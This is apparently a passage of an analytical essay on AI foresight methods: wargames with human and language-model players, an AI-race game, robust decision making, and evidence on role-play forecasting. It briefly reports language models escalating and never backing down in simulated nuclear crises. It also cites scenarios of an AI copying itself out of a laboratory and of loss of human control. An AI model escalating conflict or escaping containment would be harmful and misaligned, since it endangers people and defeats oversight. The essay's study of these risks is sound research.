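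The greater loss is that nobody plays the other side. In Two Moonshots, China exists only in the intelligence briefing, so it can't respond to an American offer or break a treaty. RAND also writes the second turn in advance. Whether a group recommends caution or mobilising against China in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, it learns a week later that AI agents were to blame. In a free game, a group that recommended mobilising might by then be at war. Its players would have to ask for help from the country they had just threatened, and that might have been the most instructive part of the exercise.

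Intelligence Rising can follow such a chain of events, but its games soon become too different to compare. A designer could combine the two methods by starting many groups from the same point and then letting rivals respond to one another. The AI Futures Project's exercises work roughly like this, but they still need enough people to fill every role.

### Language models as players

Language models can fill those roles at very little cost. They can replay a crisis thousands of times from the same opening with one rule changed, which no group of officials would agree to do. Whether the results apply to governments depends on how closely the models behave like people.

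Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a crisis with China near Taiwan and chose from 21 possible actions over two moves. The researchers also had three OpenAI models simulate such teams, in 80 games for each version of the set-up. The models' responses broadly overlapped with the experts', but the frequency of individual actions often differed. GPT-3.5 statistically matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models matched them less often. All three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets.

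The simulated discussions were a bigger problem. The models produced short statements in which players almost always agreed, even when instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did, so the simulations can't show how different leaders would act.

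This may depend on the set-up. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, also from 2024, had models play the leaders of two invented countries that wanted the same province. Each leader was either a dove, who put peace first, or a hawk, who put other national interests first. Over 20 runs of each of the three pairings, the leaders' personalities did affect the outcome. A model that plays one leader and writes its own plans may be better at keeping to a character than a model that simulates six people choosing from a list.

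Newer models can reason at much greater length about an opponent, but they still don't choose as people do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. None of them chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led to counter-escalation than to compliance. Human leaders have sometimes backed down, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. If models with this tendency played the end of Intelligence Rising, they would probably produce more wars than people do, and nobody could tell from the games alone that the models were the cause.

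### An AI race with people and models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies a much simpler AI race, which makes the comparison with people clearer. In each round, two companies choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more points immediately. Against a safe rival, it earns 2.4 points and safe development earns 1.0. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 2.0 and safe development earns 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

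The company in front at the end wins 100 points, and companies that are level share them. But a winner may then lose everything it has earned, with this probability:

chance of losing everything = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development

A company that finishes behind doesn't face this risk. The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The table gives a company's expected points in a nine-round race if both companies make the same choice every round.

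| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. At 60% and 90%, it does best by being safe if its rival is safe, but slightly or much better by being unsafe if its rival is unsafe. Both companies would prefer the safe race, but each needs some reason to trust the other.

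In an earlier experiment with people, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not clearly change how often they chose unsafe development. Their choices seemed to depend more on the rival's last move, on whether they were ahead or behind, and on their own first move. Pham and colleagues tested seven models and found that they tended towards extreme policies, while people were more varied. Two models could choose unsafe development about equally often but respond differently to a rival's move or to falling behind.

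Some models also got the current state or the expected payoff wrong, even when they could recite the rules correctly. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or relabeling the two choices, could change their later moves, although the game was the same. A researcher who looked only at the moves might mistake a calculation error for recklessness.

### When repetition helps

Running more games with a model makes an estimate more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to what people would do. Suppose people would break an AI treaty in 40% of games and a model playing the same roles would break it in 70%. An estimate from 43 human games would usually be within 15 percentage points of the true figure for people. An estimate from 4,000 model games would usually be within 1.5 points of 70%, which is about 30 points too high for people.

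Repeating a game may not produce much variety. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that models can resemble people on average, but that more capable models tend to be more deterministic. If a model makes nearly the same choice every time, running more games adds almost nothing. People who differ in temperament and experience are useful in a role-play partly because they disagree about what to do.

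Models also bring assumptions from their training data into a game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about a dispute over Greenland, with 3,840 runs planned across eight models and three languages, not all of which were completed. The study had no human players for comparison, and the paper warns that the results reflect patterns in the training data about how presidents and prime ministers are expected to behave. If much of that writing presents great powers as always racing for a new technology, the models may race too, and a researcher could mistake this for independent evidence that great powers behave that way.

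Comparing models with people need not be expensive, because researchers can reuse games that people have already played. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) took four geopolitical simulations that groups of American students had played, and gave six models the same reading material and options. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising could similarly give a model the position that a human team faced on a particular turn and check how often it made a similar choice. But they have full records of only 17 games, which is a rather small sample, and the actions that players invented would be hard to classify.

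For some purposes, the models don't have to resemble people. A designer who wants to know whether a rule by itself lowers stability can use models, or even dice, to play hundreds of games with and without it. If the pattern appears however the teams play, the 43 human games are weak evidence about human nature on that point. Models may also be the right players for the AI systems in a game. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, a person plays the AI and has to imagine how a machine would reason. A model would at least behave as one existing system actually does, including any tendency not to back down.

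## Does a larger set of scenarios capture more uncertainty?

Researchers replay games thousands of times or list millions of configurations because they expect more scenarios to cover more of what could happen. Those who map the whole space of possibilities argue that four scenarios miss nearly all of it. Their critics reply that a computer can only recombine the drivers people give it, so 15 million configurations may all leave out the same important driver. Both sides have a point, because planners can be uncertain about three different things, and adding scenarios helps much with only one of them.

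### Values, interactions and missing drivers

Suppose a government wants to know how a ban on chip exports would affect a rival's AI laboratories. It may not know how many chips the rival has in stock. Modellers call this parametric uncertainty, because it concerns the value of a known driver. The government may also not know whether a shortage would slow the laboratories down or lead them to train models more efficiently. Modellers call this structural uncertainty, because it concerns how drivers interact. The government may also have missed a driver entirely, for example if nobody has considered that the laboratories could rent computing power in a third country. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* uses the terms "parametric" and "structural" this way in an introduction for policy researchers.

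More scenarios help with uncertainty about the values of drivers, since the government can test ten stockpile sizes as easily as two. They do little for uncertainty about how drivers interact. If the analyst wrongly assumes that a shortage always slows research, all 10,000 cases in a large set will contain that mistake. More scenarios do nothing about drivers the analyst left out.

An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Britain's pandemic plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as they did with COVID-19. Adding more influenza scenarios with different death rates would not have fixed this.

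The 14 drivers that Kilian and colleagues used cover the technology, its developers and the rules they work under, but not how the public reacts. Suppose the public could accept advanced AI, organise against it or split into two hostile camps. Adding this driver would raise the number of configurations from 15.1 million to 45.3 million. Each original configuration would also be incomplete, because it would cover three futures that may need different policies.

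The main families of methods handle the three uncertainties differently.

| Method | Values of known drivers | Interactions | Missing drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two matrix | Two extremes for each of two drivers | One pair, plus whatever the writer adds | Unlikely to appear, since groups vote for familiar drivers |
| One detailed story | One value for each driver | Many, but along a single path | The writer may notice some when working out the next step |
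| Scenario network | Several | Arrows that readers can dispute | A varied group may add some |
| Morphological analysis | Every value on the list | Contradictions only | None once the list is closed |
| Cross-impact balance | Every value on the list | Direction and strength, as experts judge them | Random shocks can stand in for some |
| Automated planning, as in Polyscene | Many | Causes and effects that the analyst specifies | None |
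| Role-play | Few in any one game | Players react to one another | Players can introduce some during the game |

Ross and Ross add random shocks to test whether a scenario holds up and to push their simulated energy system from one state into another. A shock can represent an event that nobody named, but it can only act on drivers already in the model. Players can go further and invent an institution or a kind of attack that the designers had not considered.

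Comparing lists from independent groups gives a rough idea of how many drivers are missing. Suppose two groups each list 20 drivers and ten appear on both lists. Each group found half of the other's drivers, so each probably found about half of all the drivers that matter, which suggests a total of 40. Together the groups named 30, so about ten are on neither list. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The estimate will be too low if the groups think alike, as they probably do in a field as small as AI foresight.

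### Public resistance and other missing mechanisms

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that a whole class of AI scenarios, those in which people gradually lose control of AI, leaves out important social drivers. In one such scenario, by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over work, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. In another, by Kasirzadeh, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses.

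Jedlička's main complaint is that the feedback in both scenarios only makes things worse. People in them hardly reflect on what is happening or try to stop it. He describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to.
- Those who lose out may organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.
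- Early choices are hard to reverse. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846, and early decisions about open or closed AI models might last as long.
- Countries differ. The European Union's protections for workers might soften job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere.
- People may become attached to AI companions and defend them, or resent machines that limit their freedom. In one study, children bonded with robots that could not even speak within days.

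Together, these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a social singularity, a sudden change in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI. The change could come before the technology and even prevent it. Expectations can also help make a prediction come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a target that the whole industry worked to meet. A widely read AI scenario could therefore help bring about the future it describes, but few scenarios account for how their own readers might respond.

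Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they did consider a revolt. By Jedlička's own account, they expect a security apparatus equipped with AI to hold it off. They could add that resistance requires leverage, and that strikers have less of it once AI can do most of their jobs and employers need them less. The Luddite example does not support Jedlička's case much, since he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A scenario writer may also leave out resistance on purpose, to show where a trend leads if nobody stops it.

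The disagreement over public resistance depends largely on timing. People could force a change of course if they need three years to organise and AI takes ten to make their work unnecessary, but probably not if those figures are reversed. Nobody knows either figure or how one affects the other, so adding "public resistance" to a list of drivers fills a gap in the list but leaves its interaction with automation uncertain.

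Jedlička makes a good case that these scenarios are incomplete, but a weaker one that they are improbable. He concedes that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He gives no procedure for turning his mechanisms into scenarios. Other projects have already included some of these mechanisms, such as public resistance in the IMF's slower scenario.

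### Whether to attach probabilities

Each driver that critics add enlarges the set of scenarios, and a government cannot prepare equally for all of them. Forecasters say that nobody can set priorities without probabilities. If two disasters would do the same damage and cost the same to prevent, but one is a hundred times more likely, treating them alike makes no sense. Touzet and colleagues therefore want an estimate attached to every scenario. A comment on the forum post *Rebooting AI Governance* describes MTAIR, a project with a similar aim that maps the arguments about AI risk. Its team plans to turn the map into a model that estimates quantities such as the probability of a given catastrophe.

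Planners in the tradition that grew out of Shell's work generally refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios. They fear that readers will prepare for the most likely scenario and ignore the rest, and that a precise number will hide how little anyone knows.

Surveys of AI experts give some support to the second fear. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two questions cover much the same thing. In 2025, another survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. A government asking for a probability could have received very different answers depending on whom it consulted.

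Relying on probabilities can also lead planners to overlook a danger. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Many of the dangers of advanced AI are so new that nobody can say whether they fall below that threshold.

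But planners who refuse to assign probabilities still give some futures more weight than others. The same paper reports that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. A planner who counted how many scenarios needed each capability would have given terrorism 80% of the weight, even though no one had claimed that 80% of emergencies would be attacks. A larger set has the same problem if most of its scenarios are about the dangers its writers know best.

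Forecasters might do better to estimate the probability of broad conditions than of whole scenarios, because each added detail makes a scenario less likely. A government can use an estimate of how likely AI progress is to speed up without knowing which company would then be ahead.

### Gaps in AI forecasting

RAND published its review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* in April 2026. It concludes that methods for forecasting AGI are still immature, and describes five main gaps:

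- AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check who predicts it well. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over.
- A few small teams built the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tested them. Some of these models compare computers with the human brain, and modest changes in their assumptions can move the forecast by decades.
- Developers' models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, or have already seen the questions in their training data.
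- No model with tested parameters links what AI can do to its effects on the economy.
- Nobody outside the companies can follow, as it happens, how much AI research AI itself is doing.

Three of the review's eight recommendations are mainly for policymakers. The review recommends that they use forecasts to organise scenarios rather than treat one date as a policy target, ask how each forecast changes with the choices available, and decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans. Such events could include AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

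The other five recommendations are for funders, researchers and AI companies. They should bring in people from other fields, such as historians and econometricians, and pay independent teams to look for faults in the leading models. They should also test AI continuously outside the companies that build it and track several indicators more than once a year. The companies should measure how far AI has automated their research.

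Most of this would narrow uncertainty about the values of drivers, such as the current speed of progress. Models of how AI spreads through the economy would help explain how drivers interact. People from other fields probably have the best chance of finding missing drivers, because they would list different ones.

The review has gaps of its own. It largely assumes that investment and progress will continue. It describes how shortages of credit, computing power or public support could bring on another "AI winter", but does not develop that scenario. Language models wrote most of the text under human direction. The researchers found no consistent bias in the drafts, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. Some of the review's figures have also aged quickly. For example, it says the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete successfully half the time had doubled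 about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster recently. In November 2026, METR, which measures this, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

### Many cases first, a few scenarios afterwards

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, uses a large set of futures to find a small set. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as a cycle of four steps. Analysts and decision-makers first agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt and what they are uncertain about. They then use a computer model to test a policy in many plausible futures. Next, analysts search the results for groups of cases in which the policy does badly, a step called scenario discovery. Finally, they compare the costs and benefits of possible improvements, and repeat the cycle until they find an acceptable policy.

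Suppose a government plans to set up an inspectorate to test AI systems before release. It will begin when AI agents can complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 80 hours, or two working weeks. The inspectorate has to be ready before that figure reaches 640 hours, about four working months. Going from 80 to 640 takes three doublings, so

months available = 3 × doubling time in months

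The policy fails if setting up the inspectorate takes longer than that. The government is unsure of both the doubling time, which could be three to eight months, and the set-up time, which could be six to 24 months. Trying every whole number of months for the doubling time and every third month for the set-up time gives 6 × 7 = 42 cases.

| Doubling time | Months available | Set-up times that fail | Failures out of 7 |
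|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 | 12, 15, 18, 21, 24 | 5 |
| 4 months | 12 | 15, 18, 21, 24 | 4 |
| 5 months | 15 | 18, 21, 24 | 3 |
| 6 months | 18 | 21, 24 | 2 |
| 7 months | 21 | 24 | 1 |
| 8 months | 24 | None | 0 |

The policy fails in 15 of the 42 cases, but this doesn't necessarily mean a 36% chance of failure, because the cases may not be equally likely. Still, officials who relied on a doubling time of seven months would expect to have 21 months, when at METR's newer doubling time they would have less than 11.

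Scenario discovery is a search for a short description of the cases in which the policy fails, such as "a doubling time of five months or less and a set-up time of 15 months or more". Twelve cases fit this description and the policy fails in 11 of them, so the description is 92% accurate and captures 73% of the 15 failures. A broader description would capture more failures but also include more successes. An analyst can find the pattern by eye when there are two factors, but with 20 can use a program that starts from all the cases and repeatedly removes slices in which the policy mostly succeeds. A writer can then turn the result into a scenario, perhaps called "Fast progress, slow hiring", so that ministers can remember one story instead of 42 cases.

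They can also look for a better policy. Beginning at 40 hours instead of 80 gives the government four doublings and reduces the failures to nine. Passing the necessary law and hiring a core staff now might cut six months from the set-up time, which would leave six failures. Combining these steps with the 40-hour start would leave three.

This partly avoids the dispute over probabilities. Suppose that passing the law and hiring early would cost £10 million and that a failure would cost £200 million. The early work prevents nine of the 15 failures, so it is worth paying for if the chance that the future resembles one of those nine cases is above 5%. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 40% can therefore agree on what to do. They still need to judge how likely those cases are, but much less precisely than a forecast would require.

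The method handles uncertainty about the values of its variables well, but it captures an interaction between them only if the model includes it. This model assumes that the speed of AI progress does not affect hiring. If rapid progress led companies to outbid the government for skilled testers, and this added three months to the set-up time whenever the doubling time was four months or less, the original policy would fail in 17 cases.

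A driver missing from the scenarios could matter more. For example, officials might argue about whether AI has passed the 80-hour mark. RAND's review warns against automatic triggers partly because people dispute what a threshold means when it is time to apply it. A six-month argument would raise the number of failures from 15 to 27, and rerunning the original 42 cases would not have revealed this increase.

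### Has anyone done this for AI risk?

RAND researchers have used robust decision making for water supply, energy and coastal protection. Nobody appears to have published a full study of this kind, with a computer model, many simulated futures and scenario discovery, on the risks of advanced AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most underused tools in AI governance, valuable mainly because it can reveal unintended consequences and how people adapt to a rule.

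Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making but does not carry it out. He argues that planning around a single forecast leads to gridlock if people disagree about the forecast and to overconfidence if they agree. He also proposes a public register of responses. An authority would publish scenarios, such as an AI that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts. If a cloud provider planned to wait for a government order while the government planned to wait for the provider's report, the authority could see the problem before a crisis. The filings would give analysts evidence about interactions they now have to guess at, though a company might not follow its filed plan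 in a crisis.

The closest application so far is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which Mengesha wrote with four colleagues later in 2026. They chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, for each of four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers, then rated how useful government capabilities would be in each scenario. They finished only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, so the results mainly illustrate the method.

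The team compared five rules a government could use to set priorities. Under most of them, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top, which suggests that a government could start there before deciding its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

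This still differs from robust decision making. People rated the scenarios directly instead of using a model to work out what would happen, and the team chose its questions before it knew where any policy would fail. The team acknowledges that its choice of questions limits what it can find and that another team would have produced a different set of scenarios.

A full study would need a model of how companies, governments and the public respond to one another. Water planners have decades of measurements of rivers and water demand, while an AI modeller would have to rely mostly on expert judgement and a few dozen games. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several different models and working with the people whom a decision affects. For AI, one model could assume that public resistance grows as jobs disappear, and another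 that it fades as workers lose their leverage. A policy that worked well in both models would not depend on whether Jedlička or his opponents were right.

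## Do scenarios and role-play improve forecasts or decisions?

People who recommend role-play and scenarios tend to claim that these methods predict events, correct biased thinking, and lead to better decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a game could correctly predict a rival's next move and still leave its players overconfident or have no effect on what their organisation does.

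### Students against game theorists

The best evidence on prediction comes from experiments that Armstrong began in the 1970s and Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, later extended. They disguised real disputes and gave participants a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one the parties had actually made. Some participants judged which decision was most likely. Others each read a role and a description of the dispute, then negotiated with the other side until they agreed or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. Their decision counted as a forecast.

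In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) combined forecasts for eight conflicts. Role-plays produced 105 forecasts, novices using their own judgement made 354, and 23 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, made 101. The table shows how often each group correctly forecast the decision.

| Conflict | Chance | Novices' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
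|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A phone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| A steel company's managers consider building new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
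| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players were mostly students, yet they beat the game theorists in every conflict. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about one time in 256 (2⁸). When Green treated the most common result of each set of role-plays as a single forecast, it was right for seven of the eight conflicts, against three for the game theorists. Few people had expected this. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate each group's forecasts would be, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

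The advantage seems to come from the interaction. Armstrong gave 48 pairs the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked them to discuss the dispute from the decision makers' point of view, without acting it out. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) then tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and 103 second-year university students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. An analyst who writes an AI scenario alone has to imagine every government's reply, using much the same method that failed in these studies.

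### About ten conflicts

These studies reuse many of the same cases, so their results confirm each other less than they appear to. Armstrong's 2001 review covered five conflicts and reported 56% accuracy for role-play and 16% for opinion. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, reported 64% for role-play across six conflicts, four of them Armstrong's. Five of those six appear again in the table above. Altogether, the evidence covers about ten conflicts, nearly all studied by Green, Armstrong and their colleagues.

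Hindsight is a bigger worry. Only one of Armstrong's five cases was a forecast in the ordinary sense. In July 1982 a newspaper published his prediction that the football players would strike, and they did later that year. In most of the other cases, the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose the case. They may have preferred disputes with surprising endings, which would make experts look worse than they are. Green checked for this by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-play removed just under half of the game theorists' errors in both groups, which is reassuring, but four conflicts per group are too few to settle the question.

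The researchers also wrote the options for six of the eight conflicts after those conflicts had ended, so their wording could have given away the answer. Deciding which option was correct took some judgement too. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and for three of the conflicts most of them thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Role-play still scored higher on usefulness, at 6.6 out of 10, than the game theorists (4.3) or a random choice (4.1).

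Other researchers suggested that game theory might do better on different kinds of conflict. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that these concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He later added the takeover, the pay-grade dispute and the Euphrates crisis because they resembled problems game theorists had chosen to work on. The game theorists improved from 26% to 39%, while role-players scored 63%. There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, and in the earlier study they had spent about 40 minutes on each case, so the experiments compare role-play with quick opinions from clever people more than with game theory.

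They also did not include practised forecasters, who look up how often similar disputes ended in each way and revise their estimates as news arrives. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found neither group much better than guessing. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, thought that experts who systematically looked for similar past conflicts might match role-players at a lower cost.

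Armstrong also recounts that he expected reviewers to reject the 2002 paper, so he told Green, with the editor's permission, that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept it if Green dealt reasonably with their objections. Armstrong was then one of the people who assessed the paper in print. His involvement makes an outside replication more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Armstrong wanted a replication too, ideally by someone who believed in game theory, because researchers with a favourite method can influence participants without meaning to.

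### How far this carries over to AI

The experimental conflicts were short, and the parties, their demands and the available decisions were known. The steel managers had to choose whether to build no new plants, one or two. A game about AI covers a decade or more, and nobody can list the decisions in advance. After the first turn, players are responding to events made up by the facilitator and the other players.

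Errors would therefore accumulate. If a role-play predicts each important decision correctly 62% of the time, and each depends on the last, the chance of getting four in a row right is 0.62⁴, or about 15%, and the chance of getting ten right is less than 1%. Guessing would do far worse, so the role-play may still be the better guide, but its ending is too unlikely to treat as a forecast.

Armstrong expected role-play to be especially good at predicting responses to large changes, and Avin and colleagues relied on this expectation when they chose role-play for AI. The experiments hardly test the expectation, because they involved strikes, takeovers and pay claims, which are familiar events, and no participant had to imagine a technology that did not exist.

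The evidence does support using role-play for narrow questions about the near future, such as whether a company would let inspectors examine its newest model if a rival had just refused. Armstrong recommended about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another, in case the wording affects the result. If four of five groups end with a strike, he would forecast an 80% chance of one. Green estimated that ten role-plays of a single conflict cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, and that most of the cost is for writing the description. Nobody seems to have used this method to forecast a real dispute over AI.

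### Imagined futures and borrowed roles

Scenario planners hope that working through several futures will make people less attached to the one they expect. Abdelwahed and colleagues say there is mixed evidence that it counters such biases. One encouraging result comes from experiments published in 1993, in which the strategy researcher Paul Schoemaker found that people who had worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, since most people's are too narrow.

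However, imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Experts are also prone to this. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political forecasts, described similar experiments in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists who worked through detailed scenarios raised their estimates for so many of them that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest in the open-minded experts he called foxes, who could see how almost any scenario might come true. Foxes had otherwise forecast better than their colleagues.

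Suppose an official gives slow, moderate and fast AI progress chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. After reading a vivid story about each, she raises them to 35%, 55% and 45%, which add up to 135%. Dividing each by the total brings the sum back to 100%, but her estimate for fast progress has risen from 20% to 33%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. Workshop organizers who ask for probabilities before and after the stories would at least notice this change.

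Role-play can create bias, although Avin and colleagues argued that it helps people overcome psychological biases. In one experiment they cited, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave everyone the same material about a legal dispute and asked what a fair judgement would be. People who already knew they would represent the complainant gave different answers from those who would represent the defendant, because each side interpreted the material in its own favour. Avin and colleagues concluded that role-plays need large and varied groups. Such groups may have more balanced discussions, but each player will still have spent several hours interpreting the evidence from one side's point of view.

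Armstrong's most extreme case shows how strong the effect can be. He asked groups to play the board of the drug company Upjohn after medical scientists had concluded that its drug Panalba should come off the market. He invented some details to make the case against the drug obvious. None of the 83 boards withdrew it, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the ban in the courts and in politics, as Upjohn really did. When he asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% said they would keep marketing the drug. In a follow-up by other researchers, 39% of people who voted alone as a board member were willing to withdraw it, but again no board that met did so.

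This bias is useful for prediction because real directors have it too. That is a reason to take seriously the finding that no team in Intelligence Rising held back its most powerful AI over safety concerns. But the bias is a drawback for judging what governments *ought* to do, since a player who has defended a company's interests all afternoon may leave believing in them. Organisers could have players swap sides halfway through, or ask for their views again a week later.

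### Correct forecasts that nobody used

In 1999 New Zealand split up its state electricity generator, and managers at a private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new market would behave. According to Green, they played the rival companies in a series of trading simulations. They found the results so far from sensible that they ignored them, but one of the managers later told Green that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had come at some cost to the company. Similarly, Armstrong recounts that senior American officers role-played the bombing of North Vietnam during the Vietnam War and found that a limited campaign would fail, but the president chose one anyway.

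Both stories come from people who already knew the outcome, and nobody collects the cases in which leaders were right to ignore a game. Still, the stories show that a correct prediction does not always lead to a good decision.

The usual evidence that scenarios improve decisions is Shell. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the common view that scenario planning helped the company do significantly better than its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis. But Shell became the example because it did well. Suppose 50 large companies had tried scenarios, the method had no effect, and each company had a 10% chance of coming through the crisis unusually well. On average, five would have done so, and the chance of at least one is over 99%, so business schools would almost certainly have had a success to teach even though scenarios made no difference.

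Much of the story also comes from Wack, who ran the exercise. By his account, at most a third of Shell's decision centres had acted on the scenarios, so a historian could compare those centres' investments with those of the rest. The comparison would not be conclusive, because managers who paid attention to the scenarios may have been better managers in other ways.

There is almost no evidence on whether AI games improve decisions. Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 that most players wanted to play again and many wanted to read more, which shows that they enjoyed it. In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that work evaluating participants in Intelligence Rising was forthcoming, but none seems to have appeared as of December 2026. The results of such work will depend on the measure used. One stated purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and by that measure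 players who leave more worried would count as a success, even if their estimates had become less accurate.

No one appears to have documented a government policy that changed because of an AI exercise. The clearest recorded change came from writing a scenario, which led the AI 2027 team to change its own priorities.

*OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in October that leading AI companies were also holding war games about the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) adds that the companies were hurrying to brief members of Congress, and compares this with thirty years of American debate about cyberattacks. In Lawson's account of that debate, experts repeatedly treated a catastrophe as inevitable and expected Washington to act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario persuaded it sooner, and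 news reports then took the experts' worry as evidence of the threat. An exercise used this way might well change policy through fear of an invented disaster, but the change would not necessarily be an improvement.

Games can also lend authority to a decision already made. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of war games that use language models, and argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Games with human players deserve some of the same suspicion. For example, a minister who wants tighter export controls can commission a game in which rivals steal everything they can, then cite the result as evidence for the controls.

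### Scoring scenarios against events

Researchers could compare the methods by registering the scenarios each produces before the events. Several teams would receive the same briefing on the same day. Some would use a two-by-two matrix, and others would write one detailed story, build a network, run a program such as Polyscene or hold 20 role-plays. Meanwhile, independent judges would list, say, 40 events that might happen within two years, such as a government taking control of an AI company or two rival states signing an agreement on training, without showing the teams the list. Afterwards, the judges would check which events appeared in at least one of each team's scenarios.

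Polyscene's makers compared its scenarios with past wars in much this way, counting hits and false alarms. A simple score combines the two:

score = share of the events that happened which the set included − share of the events that did not happen which it included

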